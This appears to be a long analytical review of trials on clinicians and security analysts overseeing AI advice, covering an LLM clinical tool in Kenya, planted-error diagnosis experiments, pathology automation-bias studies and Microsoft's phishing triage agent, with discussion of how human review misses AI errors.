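The trial found clearer effects on clinicians' work. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians graded the records of 2,000 visits. Clinicians with AI were more likely to get a better rating for the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), the treatment plan (1.71) and the completeness of the note (1.68).

Some of this may reflect better notes more than better care, because clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record. The trial found no clear improvement in antibiotic or malaria prescribing, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or child malnutrition. Several of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could easily have missed a modest gain.

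The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. In an earlier comparison by Korom and colleagues, clinicians took longer with AI (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes). The extra time in that study came mostly in visits where the tool had run many checks, which suggests that clinicians spent it responding to the advice.

The LLM cost about 4 US cents per patient, excluding the cost of building the tool and training staff to use it. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group, but the researchers made this comparison after the trial and advise caution in interpreting it.

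### What the trial could not show about rare harms

In the researchers' comparison of serious events, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the group without AI went to hospital or died. Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's serious events to the tool. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a press release from NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research center involved in the trial, describes the tool as safe. The trial report also uses that word in its summary, but later states that finding no difference between the groups does not show that they were equally safe.

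The odds ratio for serious events was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with both a large reduction in the odds and almost a doubling. Reviewers found no harm attributable to the tool in 4,693 patients, but by a standard rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 4,693, or about 1 in 1,600. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so that rate would mean about 250 harmed patients annually. The number could be higher if reviewers missed any harm the tool caused.

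Unlike the Swedish screening trial, the Kenyan trial set no non-inferiority margin for safety, so it had no standard for judging whether its safety evidence was good enough.

### Red alerts that clinicians did not follow

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 42 pieces of advice (4.2%) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A chart in the report by Agweyu and colleagues shows what clinicians did with each kind of advice.

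| Panel's view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate (918) | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral (40) | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases. The panel considered 71.6% of their decisions unjustified, and nearly all of these (701 of 716) were decisions to follow the advice only partly or not at all. Clinicians showed some ability to tell good advice from bad, rejecting 40% of the unsafe advice outright compared with 22% of the safe advice, but they still followed 25 of the 42 unsafe recommendations at least in part.

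Clinicians failed to use good advice in far more cases than they followed bad advice. But the count doesn't measure severity, and one dangerous prescription can do more harm than many missed reminders.

The 71.6% probably overstates how often clinicians were wrong. The panel worked from records, while the clinician saw the patient and may have known the patient couldn't pay for a test. The panel was also strict about partial compliance, which it judged unjustified in 487 of 573 cases. Some alerts did not fit the situation. In the survey by Korom and colleagues, one clinician complained that the tool flagged injections in red even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and could not keep any medicine down.

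Nevertheless, showing clinicians the alerts made hardly any difference at first in the earlier study. The tool also ran silently for clinicians who couldn't see its alerts, so Penda could compare how many visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved. The rate was initially 35% to 40% in both groups. The alerts had little effect partly because responses were slow and some clinicians wrote up the visit after the patient had already gone to collect the drugs.

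Penda made the tool faster, appointed a colleague at each clinic to promote it, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others. Clinicians also learned from the tool. The share of visits in which its first check was red fell from 45% to 35%. In the later trial, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to test it under ordinary conditions.

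An ignored or unseen alert can seriously harm a patient. During the first weeks of the earlier study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts were not yet displaying reliably.

Clinicians can overrule the tool, which is the main protection against its unsafe advice but also means that much of its good advice has no effect. A better model than GPT-4o would not solve this alone, and forcing clinicians to comply would remove the protection. A milder option is to ask clinicians for a short reason whenever they dismiss a red alert. This would make them think again and give reviewers the reasons, which they now lack.

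### The earlier review of 1,469 records

A review of an older version of AI Consult seems to point to the opposite danger. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians examine 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The physicians found harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of these appeared fully or partly in the final record. The researchers calculated that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The two reviews differ in several ways that affect the comparison.

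| | Review of 1,469 records | Review of 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|---|
| How advice appeared | The clinician pressed a button to ask for it | The tool checked every visit automatically |
| Advice reviewed | Long responses covering the whole case | Responses to apparently critical problems |
| Reviewers | 30 physicians, with one reviewer for most records | A panel of six family physicians |
| Harmful or unsafe advice | 115 (7.8%) | 42 (4.2%) |
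| Harmful or unsafe advice followed at least partly | 67 of 115 (58%) | 25 of 42 (60%) |

The lower share of unsafe advice in the trial does not prove the new version is safer. Clinicians using the button may have asked for help mainly with difficult cases. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, which also covers the older version, warns that clinicians are unlikely to use a tool they have to ask for when they are overconfident. The standards for harm also differed. The earlier reviewers could count the omission of an important possible diagnosis as harmful, and one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 cases rated as major concerns.

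The gap between 58% and 22% could also come from clinicians leaving their records unchanged, which is less alarming than a preference for bad advice. When the researchers reviewed the major concerns again, they found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already entered. If the clinician then changed nothing, the harmful advice would remain in the final record and count toward the 58%. Beneficial advice counted toward the 22% only if the clinician changed something.

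The order was reversed in the trial, where clinicians followed 78% of the safe advice at least partly, compared with 60% of the unsafe advice. In both reviews, clinicians often left good advice unused and didn't reliably filter out bad advice. Neither review can show how often the AI's advice leads a clinician to abandon a correct decision. Researchers can test that more directly by planting errors in the advice.

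### What each kind of evidence can assure

Record review can show whether the advice was sound, given what the clinician had written down. It can reveal harmful advice before it harms a patient, and a few hundred records are enough to find problems that occur in several percent of cases. But the findings depend on who reviews the records. In the study by Korom and colleagues, when two physicians independently rated the same visit, their agreement on whether there was an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

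Reviewers may also rate a plan more highly because it is well written. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, by Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, tested LLM advice for health workers in Nigeria. Physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the plans made with AI, but physicians at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Laboratory tests showed no significant rise in detection of the conditions tested for.

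Korom and colleagues also reviewed visits in which the tool raised no concern. Treatment errors were less common when the tool's last verdict on the treatment was green, but their physicians still found them in 34% of those visits, compared with 68% of visits where the last verdict was red.

Process measures, such as error rates and unresolved alerts, quickly show whether the tool changes how clinicians work. Penda learned within a month that clinicians were not acting on red alerts, long before patient outcomes could have shown it. But these measures can't establish that patients benefit. In a study that OpenAI funded and helped to analyze, Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI. Yet about a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference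 that could easily be due to chance.

Patient outcomes are the most direct test, and they can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for. The Kenyan trial makes a large effect on treatment failure unlikely in either direction, but a small benefit or rare harms remain possible. Outcomes that depend on patients' own behavior can mislead. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted a prescription. A tool that prevents unnecessary prescriptions could look worse on this measure.

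Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, whereas some decision support in the United States needs approval before sale. Requiring proof that such a tool improves patient outcomes before allowing it would mean a trial of more than 100,000 people, and the tool would probably have changed before the trial ended. It would be more practical to require record review and process measures before wide use, and monitoring for serious harm afterwards. With 400,000 visits a year, Penda would see as many patients in five days as the trial followed with AI in three months. To learn from them, Penda would need to investigate serious events consistently and keep some clinicians working without the tool for comparison.

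## Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

In the summer of 2025, a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at the Lahore University of Management Sciences planted errors in GPT-4o's advice to measure how much the errors would mislead physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial.

### Six cases, three with planted errors

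The team recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate LLM answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients from written descriptions. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could open GPT-4o's unaltered advice on each case. The other half could open advice too, but the researchers had inserted errors into it for three of the six cases. The registry entry, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. The physicians could also use ordinary reference sources, and nobody had to consult the AI.

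For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had seen the errors. Each plausible diagnosis and each correct finding earned 1 point, and each next step earned up to 1. The final choice earned 18 points if it was the best answer, 9 if it was a reasonable alternative and none if it was wrong. A score of 80% therefore does not mean that a physician diagnosed 80% of the patients correctly.

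Physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice. The gap was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was 18.3 points on the final choice alone.

The average probably understates the effect of a wrong answer, because both groups had sound advice on three of the six cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the other three would be about 28 points.

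Voluntary use dilutes the effect further. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and the errors could not mislead the rest. If the whole loss fell on those who consulted it, they lost roughly 20 points across the six cases. This figure is rough because someone who consulted the AI on one case may have skipped it on another. Freedom to ignore the AI is also a weak safeguard, because physicians decide whether to open the advice before they can know whether it is wrong.

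The 14-point gap is hard to interpret because the trial had no group working without AI. Physicians in the flawed-advice group lost the benefit of good advice on three cases, and the bad advice may also have led them away from diagnoses they would have reached alone. Only the second effect is harm compared with having no AI, and the trial can't show how much of the gap it explains.

### False information or a bias toward machines

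The lower scores may reflect the ordinary effect of false information more than a bias specific to machine advice. Physicians would presumably also do worse after a mistaken laboratory result or wrong advice from a senior colleague. The trial compared right and wrong advice from a language model, so it could not show whether the same advice from a person would have had a different effect.

Another control group would help show whether false information alone explains the fall in physicians' scores or automation bias also contributed. Its members would get the same wrong advice, word for word, but believe that a human colleague had written it. If their scores fell as far as those of physicians who thought an AI had written it, false information would be enough to explain the result. If scores fell further with the AI label, that would point to automation bias. The researchers would also need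 to give correct advice under both labels, to check whether physicians follow one source more often whether it is right or wrong.

*Do as AI say* (2021), an earlier experiment with a similar design, gave radiologists and physicians from internal and emergency medicine advice that was either accurate or inaccurate and labeled as coming from either an AI or a human. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group, as one would expect if false information misleads physicians whatever its source. A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used only correct advice and found that physicians were more accurate when they thought it came from an AI, so the label can matter, at least when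 the advice is correct.

Physicians may follow a language model's wrong advice because they place special trust in machines, or because any plausible falsehood would mislead them. A wrong diagnosis is as bad for the patient either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Warning physicians about machines would address special trust in them, but if any plausible falsehood misleads physicians, they need an independent way to check the advice. A trial among security analysts found a matching result, so the problem is not limited to medicine.

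### Training, traffic lights and other remedies

All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course, but the training did not fully protect them from the model's wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unknown whether the training helped at all.

The same team then tested a warning that appears with the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time the advice for both groups contained planted errors in three cases. One group also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical test questions, along with a numerical confidence rating and a colored light for each piece of advice.

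According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three LLMs from different companies rated their confidence in the advice, and the software averaged the ratings to set the color of the light. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

Physicians who saw the reminder and the lights scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain from a simple addition, though the true effect could be small. The trial can't show which cue helped, because the physicians saw both together. It also can't show how much of the harm remained, because no physician had error-free advice throughout.

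Such a light may detect planted errors unusually easily. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's text, and one of the three models rating it was GPT-5.1, which was not especially likely to rate the alteration highly. In ordinary use, the mistake would be the model's own, so the model might rate it highly, and the other two models might make the same mistake. A trial using mistakes the model had made itself would be a harder test.

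A reminder of an AI's accuracy also has to stay correct. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) told 48 participants that an AI for classifying heart sounds was 96% accurate. More than a third were final-year medical students and the rest were physicians. They judged 40 recordings as normal or abnormal while the researchers made the AI steadily worse. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and it got all of the last ten wrong.

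Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only 12.5% said afterwards that they had noticed the decline, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Participants' confidence in their own judgment fell faster than their trust in the AI, perhaps because of the advertised 96%.

Half the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, a popular remedy meant to make people think the case through. It did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, these participants scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The first group's initial classifications were still about as accurate as before, so they were giving up correct answers they had already recorded.

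The form of the explanation may matter too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI. A plain answer or a ranked list of five diagnoses brought no clear gain. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* adds that radiologists who saw the ranked list were at higher risk of following wrong advice.

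Spitzer and colleagues suggest that visible reasoning helps physicians find the AI's errors. But the step-by-step version was also right more often, in 16 of 20 cases, compared with 15 for the plain answer and 13 for the first diagnosis on the list, so some of the gain may have come from better advice.

### More right answers, and some new wrong ones

Advice from an AI can make physicians more accurate overall and still lead them to abandon correct answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites passages for its answer. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could then change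 their own.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so a second look at the question may account for part of the improvement.

CORA was usually right, so the average reveals little about how well physicians handle its mistakes. Chanda and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 48 decisions in which a physician had started with the right answer and CORA had given a wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of them (64.6%). They did not always accept CORA's correct answers either, switching to them 64.3% of the time when their own were wrong.

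Whether physicians kept their own right answer seems to have depended on the citations. They kept it in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. A cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and physicians did not reliably notice when this happened. However, the numbers are small, and physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have rated the sources more generously.

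Citations are meant to make an AI's answer easier to check, and they did help physicians accept good advice. But a physician who glances at a cited passage that looks relevant may feel they have already checked the answer.

### Why the rates differ so much

Studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, report much lower rates of harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and again at least two weeks later with AI. Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate at a rate of about 7%. The paper cites an earlier review that found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical specialties.

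In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without AI, in sessions four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 91.7% with AI and 83.2% without it. Only 12 of the 5,264 AI-assisted readings (0.2%) involved a pathologist adopting a wrong AI answer after getting the case right alone.

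At the other extreme, *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

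These percentages answer different questions, and much of the spread comes from how often the AI was wrong and which cases the researchers counted.

| Task | Share of advice that was wrong | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 30%, after ten correct suggestions | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Skin questions | 12.5% | Right answers abandoned after wrong advice | 17 of 48 (35%) |
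| Lung tissue | 2.3% | Final diagnoses that matched the wrong advice | 93 of 120 (77.5%) |
| Lung tissue | 2.3% | Right answers replaced by the AI's wrong one, among all readings | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) |

The last two rows describe the same pathologists. The 0.2% is low mainly because the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so there was little bad advice to follow. The 77.5% is high because it includes 81 readings that the pathologist had also got wrong without AI, and the AI is very unlikely to have caused those errors.

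The figure for skin questions is comparable only with readings that the pathologist had got right alone. Guo and colleagues' counts imply at most 39 of these among the 120. In 12 of them, the pathologist switched from the right answer to the AI's wrong one. This is at least 31%, close to the 35% for skin questions. Some of the 12 switches may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings a month apart, but the lung pathologists may still have been no better than the dermatologists at resisting a wrong answer.

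Studies that plant errors may overstate how many correct diagnoses an AI would turn into wrong ones in practice, because researchers can plant errors in cases that most physicians would get right. An AI's own errors tend to fall on cases that are hard for people too. The lung pathologists working alone got at least 81 of those 120 readings wrong, or 68%, compared with 17% of all readings. This also means that a reviewer's own knowledge is least likely to help on the cases where the AI actually fails.

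The tasks also differ in the answers they allow. A pathologist estimating a percentage can move partway toward the AI's number, but a physician answering a multiple-choice question must choose one option. Rosbach and colleagues' experts did not give up correct estimates more often under time pressure, but when they did, their errors were larger. No patients were present in any of these experiments. A practicing physician can ask another question or order another test, but may also be tired and running late.

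Physicians also reject good advice, as Penda's clinicians did with many red alerts. The lung AI was right in 97.7% of readings. Pathologists ended up wrong in more than 300 of those, and right in only 26 of the 120 readings the AI got wrong, so they would have been more accurate had they always agreed with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that clinicians accepted wrong advice in some studies and dismissed or distrusted AI in others.

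### What clinician review can be relied on to do

A rule that relies on clinicians to review AI output assumes they will catch enough of the mistakes. These experiments give little support for this assumption, even when the reviewers are trained physicians who have time to think and are free to ignore the AI. Review does catch some errors. In the heart-sound study, once the AI began to fail, participants were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than when they worked without it.

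Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. Under the first, the physician and AI together must do better than the AI alone. Under the second, they must do at least as well as the physician alone. Lung pathologists using AI met only the second standard. Participants in the heart-sound study met the second standard only while the AI was working well, when oversight matters least.

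Chanda and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases in which the clinician and the AI disagree, especially those in which the AI is wrong. A regulator or hospital could ask for this evidence on a new tool. That would mean testing physicians on the AI's own past mistakes as well as planted ones, with the same citations and confidence signals they would see at work. A comparison group without AI would show whether physicians do worse with the tool than without it when the tool is wrong.

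Whether the AI tool is safe enough depends on how often it is wrong as well as how often physicians catch its errors. If physicians miss three-quarters of the errors, about 1.5% of cases end in an uncaught error when the tool is wrong 2% of the time, and 15% when it is wrong 20% of the time. The tool's accuracy therefore needs testing even when a physician signs off on every answer.

Individual physicians also cannot easily notice when a tool begins to fail, because each sees only a fraction of its cases and may not learn the right answers. A hospital can compare the AI's output with later diagnoses across thousands of patients. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should share responsibility for finding such failures, since they can monitor the system on a larger scale than a physician can.

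## A randomized trial of AI in sorting phishing reports

Microsoft has tested how well security analysts review an AI's verdicts. Many companies ask staff to report suspected phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. An analyst then decides whether each one is malicious. Microsoft sells an AI agent for this job, the Phishing Triage Agent, and in 2025 it published a randomized trial of the agent with 167 analysts. With the agent's help, analysts could find malicious emails much faster, but they often missed one when the agent had wrongly called it harmless.

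### An agent that closes what it judges harmless

The agent starts automatically when an employee reports an email. According to Microsoft, it analyzes the text, opens links and attachments in a safe environment, examines screenshots and checks data on known threats. It then labels the email malicious or harmless and explains why.

The agent closes a case itself if the label is "harmless" and leaves it open for an analyst if the label is "malicious". Under this rule, known as resolve-benign, analysts working through the open cases see only the emails the agent has flagged. They can look up a closed case and reverse the decision, but will do so only if they have a reason to check it.

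Microsoft describes closing an alert as an action that customers can easily reverse. Customers can reopen the case, but that does not undo what an attacker has done with a stolen password in the meantime. In its general guidance on security AI, Microsoft tells customers that they remain responsible for reviewing the output and warns that relying on it too heavily could lead to missed threats. An analyst who works only on open cases does not review the closed ones, where missed threats could be hidden.

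The rule may also skew what the agent learns. Analysts can correct a verdict and save the correction as a lesson for similar emails. In one of Microsoft's examples, an analyst tells the agent not to flag emails from a training company unless a link leads to malware. Analysts who see only flagged emails can correct false positives but have little chance to correct false negatives, because the agent has closed those emails. Over time, their lessons could make the agent more likely to close emails. Administrators can control who gives feedback and delete bad lessons, but neither measure supplies the missing corrections of false negatives.

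### How the trial worked

Each analyst had a queue of 25 emails and judged each one malicious or not. Microsoft randomly assigned the analysts to three groups.

| Group | Analysts | Order of the queue | Agent's verdict | Analysts with under a year's experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52 | Not sorted by AI | None | 16 |
| Hidden verdicts | 59 | Sorted by the agent | Hidden | 17 |
| Visible verdicts | 56 | Sorted by the agent | Shown, with an explanation | 11 |

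The first two groups worked from the same task page, so a difference between them points to the effect of sorting. A difference between the second and third groups points to the effect of seeing the agent's verdict and reasons. The third group had the fewest beginners, and Microsoft adjusted for experience when it estimated the agent's effect on accuracy.

For each email, analysts could open a folder of evidence. In the third group, the verdict appeared directly above the question they had to answer, while the explanation was in a separate file in the folder. Analysts could follow the verdict without reading the reasons. Microsoft had planted errors among the verdicts to see how analysts would handle them.

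Microsoft based analysts' pay on both accuracy and speed. A correct answer earned one point for a harmless email and four for a malicious one. Microsoft then ranked analysts by multiplying their percentile for accuracy by their percentile for speed, which gave the two equal weight. It paid the top tenth $85 and most of the others $35.

The scoring also rewarded caution. If p is the chance that an email is malicious, answering "malicious" earns 4p points on average and answering "harmless" earns 1 − p. An analyst trying only to maximize points should therefore answer "malicious" whenever p is above 20%. A missed attack can cost a company far more than four times as much as a false alarm, so the best threshold at work may be lower still.

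### Where the gain of 6.5 times comes from

Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it, or 3.1 times as many under pessimistic assumptions. These figures describe a queue that contains only flagged emails, as it would under resolve-benign. Microsoft calculated the rate for each group as

malicious emails found per minute = (share of the queue that is malicious × share of those that analysts recognize) ÷ average minutes per email.

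The agent changes the malicious share of the queue from the base rate among reported emails to the agent's precision. Suppose 10% of reported emails and 90% of the emails the agent flags are malicious. If analysts spend as long on each email as before and recognize the same share of malicious ones, they will find nine times as many per minute, only because they no longer read most of the harmless emails.

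The trial's figures suggest that most of the real gain also came from the shorter queue. Analysts without AI had a recall of 0.79, so even perfect recognition could have raised their rate by a factor of only 1.27. The shorter queue and any change in reading speed must therefore account for a factor of at least 5 to explain the 6.5-fold gain, or about 2.4 to explain the pessimistic figure of 3.1. Faster reading of the malicious emails is unlikely to be the cause, because analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on those. The agent's explanations also helped. Microsoft found that both they and the sorting made analysts significantly more efficient.

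The gain also depends on how many reported emails are malicious. If half of a company's reported emails are malicious, an agent with 90% precision could raise the malicious share of the queue only from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8. Staff who recognize phishing well would report fewer harmless emails, so the agent would have fewer to remove.

Microsoft's formula for productivity includes the agent's precision but not its recall, so malicious emails that the agent wrongly closes do not lower the result. In an invented example, users report 1,000 emails, 100 of them malicious. Analysts take two minutes per email and recognize 80% of the malicious ones they read. Two agents each have 90% precision, but one flags 90 of the malicious emails and the other flags only 45.

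| | No agent | Agent with 90% recall | Agent with 45% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails that analysts read | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Minutes of work | 2,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Malicious emails found | 80 | 72 | 36 |
| Found per minute | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Malicious emails missed | 20 | 28 | 64 |

Both agents make the team nine times as productive, but with the second agent the team misses more than half of the attacks. A buyer therefore needs to know the agent's recall as well as the productivity figure.

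Microsoft's marketing has blurred the distinction between finding malicious emails faster and finding more of them. Microsoft's *Agents built into your workflow* (2025) says analysts detected malicious emails "up to 550% faster", which is equivalent to 6.5 times as fast. Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, left out time and referred to 6.5 times more malicious alerts. Microsoft (2026) made the same claim about emails and attributed it to "independent" randomized studies, although the company had run the trial of its own product. Analysts without AI found 79% of the malicious emails, so analysts with AI could not have found 6.5 times as many in the same set.

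The same announcements report a 77% improvement in verdict accuracy. This figure cannot refer to recall, because increasing a recall of 0.79 by 77% would put it above 1. Verdict accuracy also covers harmless emails, and a team can get better at classifying those while still missing attacks.

The trial report also labels the units in its table of times inconsistently. The figures fit minutes per email in some places and minutes per 25-email queue in others. This doesn't affect a ratio such as 6.5 if both groups' times are in the same unit, but it matters to anyone using the table to estimate how many analysts a team needs.

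### When the agent wrongly says "harmless"

Analysts who saw the AI agent's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly labeled "harmless", while analysts without AI missed 17% of the same emails. Seeing the wrong verdict was associated with about 29 additional misses per 100 such emails.

The opposite mistake had less effect. Analysts were not significantly more likely to call a harmless email malicious when the agent had wrongly flagged it. This fits Microsoft's conclusion that analysts did not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts, though the trial may have been too small to detect a modest effect. This kind of mistake is also less serious, because it usually adds a few minutes of checking, whereas a wrong "harmless" verdict can let an attacker in.

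*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* distinguishes reliance, which means accepting the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong, from compliance, which means acting on an alarm. By these definitions, the analysts showed too much reliance but no clear excess of compliance.

The agent's explanations may account for some of the difference. In one sample from the trial, the agent calls an email malicious because it contains a fake notice from the document-signing service DocuSign that links to a site the company does not own. An analyst can confirm this by looking at the link. In another, the agent clears a newsletter because it found no sign of phishing or malware. To check that, the analyst has to redo most of the investigation, looking for anything the agent might have missed.

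*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. An explanation of a "harmless" verdict could be more useful if it listed what the agent could not establish. The newsletter, for example, came from a first-time sender whose web domain had no known reputation, and an analyst could have checked both points.

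Analysts may also have saved time by skimming the emails that the agent marked harmless. Microsoft reports that the agent led them to shift their attention toward malicious emails, and said in its 2026 announcement that they triaged up to 78% faster. Skimming would explain both the greater speed and the additional misses. The pay scheme would have encouraged it, but a real backlog also does.

As in the GPT-4o trial with physicians, no group received the same wrong verdicts from a human colleague, so the extra misses may not reflect a special trust in machines.

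The planted errors may also have been easier to catch than an agent's own. Analysts without AI missed 17% of the wrongly cleared emails and about 21% of malicious emails overall (a recall of 0.79), so the wrongly cleared ones were no harder than average. If an agent's own errors fall on cases that people also find hard, as the lung AI's errors did, human review would help less than the trial suggests.

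### Did analysts find fewer attacks overall?

Recall was 0.70 with an agent that was 80% accurate and 0.79 without AI. Taken at face value, this difference means nine more missed attacks for every 100 malicious emails. But the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the agent reduced recall.

By the formula used earlier for the Kenyan trial, each group would have to judge about 364 malicious emails to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 0.70 and 0.79. That is six or seven per analyst if the groups are the same size as in this trial. As in Kenya, the real requirement would be higher, because judgments by the same person tend to be alike.

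A company considering resolve-benign needs stronger evidence than a finding of no significant loss. It could set a non-inferiority margin for recall, as the Swedish mammography trial did for interval cancers.

Resolve-benign also limits the team's recall to that of the agent. If an agent flags 80% of malicious emails and closes the rest, the team's recall cannot exceed 0.80, even if analysts recognize every attack they see. If they recognize 90% of the flagged attacks, recall is 0.72. The agent's recall therefore has to be high before a company lets it close cases.

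### Is it worth reviewing the emails an agent has cleared?

The paper infers from the trial that analysts add little protection by reviewing emails the agent has cleared, because they tend to agree with the "harmless" verdict they see. On this view, a company may as well let the agent close those emails and have analysts spend their time on the flagged ones.

Earlier work on automation gives the argument some support. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when an automated aid was less reliable, but still fewer than people who worked manually. Analysts may therefore check an agent poorly even when they know it makes mistakes.

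But analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict still caught 54% of the attacks it had cleared. How much protection that adds depends on how many attacks the agent clears. At the trial's rate, analysts reviewing the cleared emails would catch about 11 of every 100 attacks if the agent clears 20, but only about one if it clears 2. The author's inference is reasonable for a very accurate agent and much weaker for one that is right 80% of the time. Whether the additional catches justify the analysts' hours also depends on how much damage a missed attack does.

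The same figures support the opposite conclusion, that a company should keep human review but change how people do it. The obvious change is to hide the AI's verdict from reviewers. Analysts without AI caught 83% of the wrongly cleared emails. If reviewers did as well, they would catch about 17 of the 20 attacks in the example.

A milder option is to have analysts record their own answer before they see the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research in which this reduced over-reliance, but the results vary. *AI Watchdog* reports that three measures intended to make people think before accepting an AI's recommendation failed to reduce bias among 373 participants assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the heart-sound study, participants recorded correct answers and then changed them after seeing the AI's. A team could send disagreements to a second analyst so that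 the first can't change a correct answer.

### What a blind review would involve

Removing the label from the screen is not enough to hide the agent's verdict. Analysts who receive a batch of closed emails know that the agent cleared them all. If a queue lists suspicious emails first, analysts may also guess the verdict from an email's position. For the review to be blind, a team would have to mix closed and flagged emails in random order and hide the verdicts on both.

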